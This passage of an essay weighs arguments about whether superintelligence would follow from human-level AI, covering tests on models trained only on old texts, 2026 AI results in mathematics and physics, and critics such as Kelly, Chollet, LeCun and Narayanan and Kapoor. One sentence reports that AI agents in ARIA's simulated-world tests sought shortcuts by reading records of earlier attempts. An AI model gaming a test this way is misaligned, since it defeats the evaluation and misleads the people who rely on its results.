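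There was almost no evidence from which to reach a new theory of gravity by induction. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches its weight. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. An AI that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. It might also have added Vulcan, since one extra planet is a much smaller change than a new theory of space and time.

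An AI could get further towards general relativity by deduction. Zahavy accepts that it might notice the conflict between Newton's physics and the laws of electromagnetism. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might also avoid the mistake of 1913, when Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations and lost two years. But deduction cannot supply its own starting assumptions. Einstein arrived at one of his, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable, by imagining how motion would feel. Zahavy thinks language models lack the sensory grounding to do this.

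The argument is strong against a system that only fits data, but developers can also reward simplicity, consistency and the range of facts a theory explains. The conflict between Newtonian mechanics and electromagnetism was a clear sign that something was wrong, and Zahavy agrees that AI could find that conflict. As a remedy, he suggests adding models that simulate the physical world. His case is therefore against language models as he describes them, and it leaves open whether other AI systems could make the leap to a new theory.

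### Models trained only on old texts

Several teams have now tried versions of the Einstein test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes one by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. He then gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the suggestion and failed most of the time.

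A larger model did somewhat better at a different task. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They tested whether models trained on this old text could write programs in Python, a language from 1991, after seeing a few examples. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, and larger models solved more. All the correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was shown a program that encoded text with a simple cipher, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

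These failures are weak evidence for the abstraction barrier, because the models are small and were trained on little text. Llama 3, an ordinary language model from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly sixty times as many as talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which nobody would expect to discover general relativity. There may not be enough old text to test the most advanced methods fairly, unless reinforcement learning can make up the difference.

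A success could also be misleading, because later knowledge gets into the training data through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie's output correctly gave 1933 as the year Franklin Roosevelt became president and included the names of some of his laws. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after a model's cutoff date suggest that its training data included later material.

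Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not solve the problem, because such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Hiding the names of theories is not enough either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a language model had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. The model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 53 percent, about the same as guessing, when the names and supporting statistics were removed. Even then, it recognised relativity every time because it knew the formula.

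Testing AI in invented worlds avoids both problems. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover, so no old book can contain the answer. The agents still looked for shortcuts, and in early runs some tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of investigating the world.

An experiment with simulated planets shows how a model can predict well and still miss the underlying law. Zhang reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. This is evidence against that way of training, but not against machines in general. Zahavy notes that other programs have extracted equations from data and rediscovered conservation laws from simulated motion.

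### A proof that human-level AI is out of reach?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that learning to behave like a human from data is computationally intractable, which means that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. Their proof has five steps:

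1. Imagine an engineer with ideal conditions: perfect examples of how people behave in different situations, and any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
2. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves as a person might noticeably more often than random guessing would. The method must be fast, in the sense that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.
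3. Now consider another problem. Someone supplies examples and promises that either a short program fits them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which is true. Earlier work in complexity theory showed that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast solution would also solve a huge class of notoriously difficult problems.
4. If the engineer had a fast learning method, it could solve this second problem. The engineer would give it the examples and then test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if not, none does.
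5. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. The engineer's fast learning method therefore cannot exist either.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof's fourth step requires a learning method that works on any examples the second problem supplies, including ones constructed to be as difficult as possible. But a method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, which may have a structure that makes it much easier to learn. Similarly, airlines can schedule their flights even though scheduling is NP-hard in general.

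According to Guerzhoy, anyone who wants to repair the proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in assumptions that make a particular learning system better at some patterns than others. A defender could correctly reply that human behaviour is extraordinarily varied and that nobody has proved it easy to learn, but this would leave open the question that van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have settled.

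The proof would also rule out something machines already do. None of its steps uses any fact about people, so the same reasoning applied to proteins would show that no machine can learn to predict their shapes from data, as AlphaFold does. Even a sound proof would apply only to learning to behave like a human, and AlphaZero surpassed human players without learning to imitate them.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, a complex system whose parts keep changing how they interact and whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. They say mathematics cannot model such a system accurately enough for a computer to reproduce its behaviour, and conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence.

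The weather is also a complex system, and computers forecast it usefully without modelling every movement of the air. More importantly, developers don't need a model of the brain to build a machine that does the same work, just as aircraft designers don't need a model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, but ChatGPT appeared in the same year as their book. They could answer that language models do not truly understand conversation, but that answer would no longer be a prediction about what machines can do.

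### Did the discoveries of 2026 need new concepts?

AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, which rules out the simplest version of the sceptics' claim, that AI can only repeat what people already know. Solving such problems is a weaker test of the abstraction barrier, because a solution may need only an unfamiliar combination of old ideas.

In May, AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Zhang, Mullainathan considers this a genuine conceptual advance. He says the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than finding the answer by simple brute force. He also says it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity with perhaps a small element of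 transformation.

The Jacobian conjecture concerned when a set of polynomial formulas can be run in reverse. The counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable is another set of formulas, so writing it down required no new concept. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to have been found by brute force. The AI must have had some way of narrowing the search, though that could still have been a clever use of known algebra.

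*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an AI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures. The proof's wide consequences are not evidence of new concepts, because mathematicians had already worked out how these conjectures depend on one another and identified the most valuable problem in the group.

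Matrix multiplication may be the best evidence that AI went beyond standard methods. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), describes OpenAI's proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and no fewer. Earlier research had shown that the usual tools could not have produced either half of this result:

- For decades, the fastest methods came from refining one construction by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2015), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, proved that a wide class of such refinements could never get below n^2.3078.
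- To show that a task needs many operations, researchers often use "rank methods", which turn the question into one about the rank of an ordinary matrix. Efremenko, Garg and colleagues (2018), in *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity*, proved that these methods can never establish a requirement of more than about 8n² multiplications. For large matrices, n^2.25 is greater than that.

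The AI therefore did more than extend these methods. It may have formed a new concept, or it may have borrowed an idea from another part of mathematics, as people often do to get past such obstacles.

AI has also made rapid progress on research problems in physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues built from unpublished results. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. The best models solved about 60 percent of them in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 percent. The solutions had never appeared online, so the models could not have memorised them. But physicists chose the problems and knew that each had an answer, so the test does not show whether AI can find the right question or replace the underlying theory.

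Even if the barrier exists, these results make it less of an obstacle to ASI than it first appears. Most expert work combines and explores known ideas, and AI could become far better than people at that without ever inventing a concept as basic as force. The barrier would matter most in fields where progress depends on a new theory. A system that could not contribute there might still outperform every individual scientist, but it could fall short of the DeepMind standard for ASI.

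The evidence against the barrier would be clearer if an AI introduced a concept to solve one problem and people then found it useful for many others. Évariste Galois used groups to study equations around 1830, and groups later became essential in geometry and physics. Mathematicians took decades to appreciate his work, so it is too early to conclude much from whether they have adopted any concept from the proofs of 2026.

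## The case that there is no single scale of intelligence to climb

Other critics reject an assumption behind the objections so far, that intelligence is something a machine can have more or less of. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities with no common measure, "far more intelligent than people" may have no definite meaning, and then nobody can say whether ASI would follow from AGI. The best-known of these critics are the technology writer Kevin Kelly, the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor.

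### Many kinds of thinking

In the 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to the old belief in a ladder of life with people at the top. Every species alive today has about three billion years of ancestors, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks a ladder of minds is just as mistaken. No scientist can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, far more than most people could remember, but it is much worse than people at nearly everything else.

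Kelly expects AI to follow the same pattern. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, but nobody calls it superhuman, because people can do many other things. He predicts that future systems will be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, thinking in ways no animal does, just as aeroplanes fly in a way no bird does. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so an all-purpose mind will do each job worse than a specialised one. Machines as a group surpassed human muscles long ago, but no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same to be true of thinking.

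He also asks why the limit of intelligence could not be at or only slightly above the human level. The limit is clearly higher than that for single abilities such as arithmetic and chess.

### Better at everything at once

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, two minds can be ranked unless each is better at something. A laptop from 2026 is faster and lighter than one from 1986 and has more memory, so we can call it better without deciding how much each feature matters. Similarly, a system that exceeded people at every mental ability would be more intelligent under any weighting of those abilities. The Legg-Hutter score is one such weighting, and critics can reject it without affecting this point. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that anyone reading it is smarter than a mouse, however many dimensions intelligence has. *Multiple Intelligences,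 and Superintelligence*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, also found Kelly's arguments unconvincing.

Kelly does rank some minds. His list of possible future minds includes one like a human mind but faster, which he calls the easiest to imagine. It also includes a mind that can create a greater mind, which can then create a still greater one. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and "greater" only makes sense if minds have some order.

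His comparison with machines is also less of a problem for ASI than it seems. Nobody can merge a crane, a train and a loom into one useful machine, but a program can easily call other programs. If one AI system passed each task to the right specialist program, its users could treat the collection as a single system.

A mind that is better at everything could still be very unlikely. Suppose intelligence consisted of ten unrelated abilities. The chance that one randomly chosen mind would beat another at all ten would be 1 in 1,024. With 20 abilities, it would be about one in a million. Developers do not pick minds at random, and they can work on whatever their systems do badly. But their task would be much easier if improving one ability usually improved the others.

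### Do AI abilities rise together?

So far, language models that do well on one test have mostly done well on others. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human test scores. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests tend to rise together. In data that included 1,232 language models, a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation in performance. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern, since combining many tests into one scale works well only if their results usually move together.

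This does not prove that the models have a single faculty of intelligence. Older children are better than younger ones at both reading and running, although these are different skills. In the same way, a larger model with more training data may be better at many unrelated tasks. But whether ASI would follow from AGI depends less on the cause of this pattern than on whether it continues. If the same investment keeps raising many abilities at once, developers do not have to improve each one separately.

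The choice of tests is a more serious weakness, because most are written questions about language, mathematics, science or programming. If the tests also included folding laundry and running a shop for a year, the results would probably be less uniform. Abilities that rise together can also pass the human level at very different times, as the uneven results of current models show. The correlation makes broad superiority more plausible but doesn't show that the remaining weaknesses will disappear.

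### Intelligence outside the brain

Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, made a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he wrote that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the brain is one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Human intelligence is largely stored in civilisation, and people's surroundings now limit it more than their brains do. If so, a better brain on its own would achieve little.

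The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, responded the same year with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as an almost supernatural power. MIRI replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

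The second comparison supports Chollet, because people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as we do and differed mainly in the knowledge their civilisation had. The chimpanzee is a better counterexample. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none of them learned physics, which shows that culture, though very useful, helps only a brain that can absorb it.

AI systems absorb much of human culture during training, and they can add to it. Millions of copies that shared their discoveries would be more like a civilisation than an isolated brain. If Chollet is right, the quality of that shared work would matter more than the intelligence of any one copy. AI collectives could then still lead to superintelligence, and would be a more important route to it.

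Chollet has since spent years trying to measure the kind of intelligence that AI lacks. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how hard the tasks are. His ARC-AGI tests therefore present unfamiliar puzzles that prior knowledge does little to solve. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" and called for tests of how efficiently AI explores new environments and works out their rules. Fast Company reported that when his next test, ARC-AGI-3, came out, people could master it but most AI systems could not.

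Like the weaknesses in continual learning and planning, this is mainly a reason to doubt that AGI is near. The gap can also close quickly, as it did for Google's models on the first ARC-AGI test.

### Are people general?

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, attacked the idea of general intelligence on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". People are terrible at chess, he said, because they cannot remember and search enough possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him explaining the illusion by saying that people are general across all the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they cannot. In an earlier talk in Paris,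 which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, LeCun said this was why Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence".

Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

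Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant because real brains have neither, and that under realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

No brain could learn most of the possible rules for classifying even small pictures. A grid of 300 pixels, each black or white, can show 2^300 pictures. That is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A rule that answers yes or no for each picture therefore consists of about 10^90 answers. Almost all such rules have no pattern that would allow a description shorter than the full list, so a brain would have to store every answer.

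No computer could learn them either, and nobody would want it to. ASI only has to outperform people in the domains people work in, which are part of the tiny fraction with useful patterns. LeCun's argument even supports the case for ASI, because if evolution gave people a narrow set of skills for survival, there is little reason to think human performance is near the limit in mathematics, engineering or anything else our ancestors did not need.

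### One machine or many specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge it by how quickly it learns, because a checklist of skills would never be complete.

Their main reason for preferring specialists is the No Free Lunch theorem, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. There are eight possible strings. For each pair of opening digits, one string ends in 0 and the other in 1, so every rule for guessing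 is right for exactly four of the eight. A program can do better only if some strings are more likely than others and its rule favours the likelier ones.

The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, including problems without any pattern, but it still allows for one system that is better than people at everything people do. The real world has patterns that appear in many fields, and a system that learns them can reuse them. Statistics, for instance, is useful in both medicine and finance.

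Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialisation, because a system that divided a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They cite evidence that training a model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and give AlphaFold as an example of what specialisation can achieve. They conclude that different AI systems should be used for folding proteins and folding laundry.

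People care about a large but finite number of tasks, and computing power has been growing rapidly. With equal resources, a specialist may well be better than a general system at its own task, but the general system could still be much better than any person. General training can also help. Anthropic's Fable is a general-purpose model that both writes software and finds counterexamples in algebra. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves point out that some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network, which lets one system combine breadth with specialisation.

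An SAI would be very close to an ASI. If it could learn to exceed individual people at any task, it would far surpass the definition of AGI, and it would need only enough time and computing power to acquire the skills. It might still fall short of the DeepMind standard for ASI. LeCun is much more sceptical about today's language models, which he does not expect to reach human-level intelligence. He objects only to this method of building such a system and advocates others, particularly models that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan.

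### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for focusing on power instead of intelligence. They argue that intelligence is poorly defined, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People gained their present power through knowledge, institutions and technology, not by evolving better brains. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools.

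In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) imagines a time traveller from the ancient past. Modern people would seem superintelligent to the traveller because of what they have learned and the tools they use. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. He therefore thinks the relevant contest is between AI acting alone and people using AI, and that people can win it.

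In his slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives three reasons why performance on a task may be limited. Chess is limited by computation, so a faster machine wins easily. Writing has intrinsic limits, since a text can presumably be only so good. Medical research is limited by knowledge, which has to come from trials that can take more than ten years. Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess.

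In the keynote he compares many tasks to weather prediction, where chaos sets a limit. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days. No superintelligence could predict the exact weather a year ahead. But nobody has counted how many tasks are like this, and biologists before AlphaFold might have believed that protein structure prediction was one of them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that people had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy on it, while AlphaFold reached about 90 percent, so the earlier limit was only a limit on human ability.

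Narayanan also denies that AGI leads automatically to ASI. He separates self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and says that none of them implies any of the others. That is correct by definition, but the claim that ASI would follow is a prediction about what developers and their systems would do next, and one event can make another likely without logically implying it. He accepts that self-improvement might one day break with past patterns, after which his framework would no longer apply.

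The comparison between AI and people who use AI has a different problem. A person who simply passes on the AI's answer will do exactly as well as the AI alone, so AI could never outperform people with AI, even if the people contributed nothing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to chess, where teams of a person and a computer used to beat the best computers. Since about 2013 the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can do little better than defer to the computer in chess, but regard chess as unusual. Researchers could test their claim by measuring how much better the AI does with a skilled person than without one.

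The distinction between intelligence and power is still useful. An AI with superhuman abilities would have little power if it could only answer questions and nobody acted on its answers. It would still be an ASI, because ASI is defined by performance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people are not always brilliant, but they hire brilliant people, and an AI could hire people too. That is a reason to expect intelligence to lead to power, but whether it does depends on what people allow AI systems to do.

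### Is there room above the best forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, they explain that forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly unpredictable.

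A common measure of forecasting error, the Brier score, shows how this could happen. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that, given all the available information, an election candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an expected error of 0.21:

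0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Another forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected error of 0.22. Even perfect judgement would reduce the error by less than 5 percent.

But the floor depends on the available information. If a better forecaster found evidence that raised the probability to 95 percent, the expected error would fall to about 0.05. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have given people the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with modern training, data and tools, and that the floor could fall as these improve. They expect both sides to benefit, because simple tools can help expert teams use almost all the available information.

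The forecasting website Metaculus has tested AI against people several times. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI forecasters took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the contest, which was open to people and machines. But winning an open contest takes some luck and is not the same as beating a trained team.

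Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a closer test of the prediction. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year earlier the professionals led by 20 points. Metaculus's scores are logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a 20-point lead means giving roughly 22 percent more probability to what happened, and a 0.26-point lead means giving about a quarter of a percent more.

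The prediction held in this test, since a tie is not a meaningful win for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* had described Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, which was premature in the case of forecasting teams. But AI closed nearly the whole gap in one year.

Two close results in a row could mean that both teams are near a ceiling, or that AI has just drawn level and is about to move ahead. The gap between the teams does not measure how far either is from the best possible forecast. If the scores stay level for several more years while AI improves greatly at other tasks, the case for a ceiling will become much stronger. A growing lead for AI over professionals who also use AI would refute it.

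Even if forecasting accuracy has a real ceiling, AI would have other advantages. It could match the accuracy of a team of ten professionals while forecasting thousands of questions in an hour, far more than the team could study in a week. A ceiling in forecasting also would not imply one in mathematics or engineering, where chance plays a much smaller part. Persuasion has no comparable public contest, and an experiment that tried to make people act against their own interests would be hard to justify.

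### Words or predictions?

Part of this disagreement is about words. LeCun and Hassabis both expect machines that can do much more than people, but they disagree about whether to call them "general". Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". That description fits a mind with unlimited power or an exact position on a single scale, but a system that outperforms people in virtually all domains is neither incoherent nor known to be impossible. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan is more moderate. Cerf (2026) reports in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that when an interviewer suggested he found the concept absurd, Jordan called it "a science-fiction term".

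Some of the disagreement is about time. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that common claims about superintelligence combine a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a rapid takeoff, but they do not claim that AI progress will stop at the world they describe, and they do not know what would come after it.

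The critics also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

| Possible result | Who expects otherwise |
|---|---|
| One AI system does everything that an average person does, and does it better | Kelly |
| A general system beats specialists that had the same resources, in most fields | Goldfeder and colleagues |
| AI alone forecasts geopolitical events clearly better than trained teams with software | Narayanan and Kapoor |
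| Skilled people add almost nothing to the work of AI in most occupations | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The second result matters least for whether ASI would follow from AGI, because a collection of specialist AIs could also outperform people. The fourth matters most. If skilled people kept improving on the best AI's work in most occupations, AI would lack something those people had and would not be an ASI. If they stopped improving on it in one occupation after another, as happened in chess, the lack of a single scale would give little reason to doubt that AI had surpassed them.

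## The case that advanced AI would not look like intelligence

An AI could outperform people at nearly everything without anyone recognising it as a superintelligence. Writers have given different reasons for expecting this. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced ability spread across many services, with no single mind to notice. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined machines too strange for people to understand. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that people stop calling a skill intelligent once a machine has it.

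One way to compare these ideas is to imagine a company that makes household appliances and has no human staff. Thousands of AI agents design the products, order parts, manage contract factories and answer customers. Each agent is about as capable as an ordinary office worker, but the company has outperformed every competitor run by humans for ten years.

### Ability without a single mind

Drexler, an engineer, argues that people picture superintelligence as a mind because the only high-level intelligence they know belongs to human minds. He proposes a different model, comprehensive AI services, in which many AI systems each perform particular tasks, such as translating documents or designing aircraft, and some develop new services or better AI. Together they can do almost anything their users ask, although no single system has to be able to do everything.

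Translation is one of his examples. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would only turn one text into another and then stop. It would not need long-term plans, or even to exist between jobs.

Animals exist as separate individuals, learn from their own experience and have to keep themselves alive. Drexler thinks researchers often assume that advanced AI will have similar features, although engineers can build it without them. For instance, developers can train self-driving cars on the combined experience of a fleet, and start or delete copies of the software as needed.

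Drexler still expects AI services to reach a superintelligent level, with recursive self-improvement happening across the whole research process instead of inside one machine. He thinks these services would probably come before any single agent with general intelligence. In that case, ASI would already exist when the first AGI agent appeared, so it would not follow from one.

He also writes that people would be inclined to say general, high-level AI existed if a coordinated pool of AI resources could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss its tasks in conversation, design spacecraft and develop the next generation of AI. Anyone could observe these achievements without finding a mind behind them.

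Part of Drexler's account now looks wrong, because the leading developers build general-purpose models, and the same model can translate, write software and prove theorems. But people often run such a model as many short-lived agents with different tools and instructions, which is closer to his account than to one continuous mind.

### Companies and markets as precedents

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit to argue that some organisations are already agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks companies and states can meet these conditions, and that one can see them as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

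A group can even hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three agents in the appliance company consider a new kettle, and the company will launch it only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

| | Will people buy it? | Can a factory make it? | Is it legal? | Should the company launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes | no |
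| Agent C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

If the company takes a majority vote on each question and then applies its rule, it will launch the kettle, although every agent opposes the launch. Deciding this way can give the company better judgement than any of its agents. If each agent answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a single agent gets all three answers right only 51 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the majority.

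Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. The disagreement matters for questions such as who is responsible when a company causes harm, but much less for ASI, because a system can outperform every human organisation whether or not philosophers call it an agent.

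Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, extends the comparison to markets. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), he argues that all three reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or the boxes on a form, and find patterns in more information than any person could handle. The economist Brad DeLong similarly calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025). Danzig writes that people first found markets and bureaucracies artificial and alienating, but that these concerns faded. People might get used to a superintelligent economy in the same way and never feel that they had met a superior intelligence.

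These comparisons also show why it matters whom an AI has to outperform. No individual could design and build an airliner, but aircraft manufacturers do it routinely. If a company counted as an AI, and a superintelligence had only to outperform individuals, superintelligence would have existed for centuries. The DeepMind standard avoids this conclusion by requiring a system to outperform large organisations. To meet that standard, the appliance company would have to dominate virtually every field, not just one industry.

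### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the traditional picture of one mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with, eventually, trillions of AI agents.

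They also cite their own research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced something like a debate between different points of view, and the researchers found that this helped explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only accurate answers made such debates more common.

This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weak evidence against a single powerful mind, because the whole debate takes place inside one model, just as one person can silently argue both sides of a question. The historical argument is stronger, but people had to cooperate partly because nobody could enlarge or copy a brain, and developers can do both with AI.

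Evans and colleagues assume that intelligence will become radically more powerful, and their argument is about the form it will take. Some other writers who see AI as a social technology are more dismissive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces current debates to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls it a scandal that the old dream of a singularity still shapes them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) more narrowly compares large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise information that people have produced. This comparison describes how the models work and does not imply a limit on how capable they could become.

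The social view cannot be tested if the system has no boundary. Evans and colleagues write that in a very real sense the intelligence explosion is already here, in reasoning models, in people who work with AI and in growing networks of agents. But if the superintelligence is civilisation, including its people, then every human achievement is also the system's own, and there is nothing left to compare it with. By contrast, researchers could draw a boundary around the appliance company, count everything it bought from outside, and compare its results with those of human firms that had the same money and suppliers.

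### Minds unlike ours

The philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that this space includes every mind that has evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, those that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Sloman rejected the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", and that it has many divisions (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). An AI could therefore have some of the capacities that make up a human mind and lack others.

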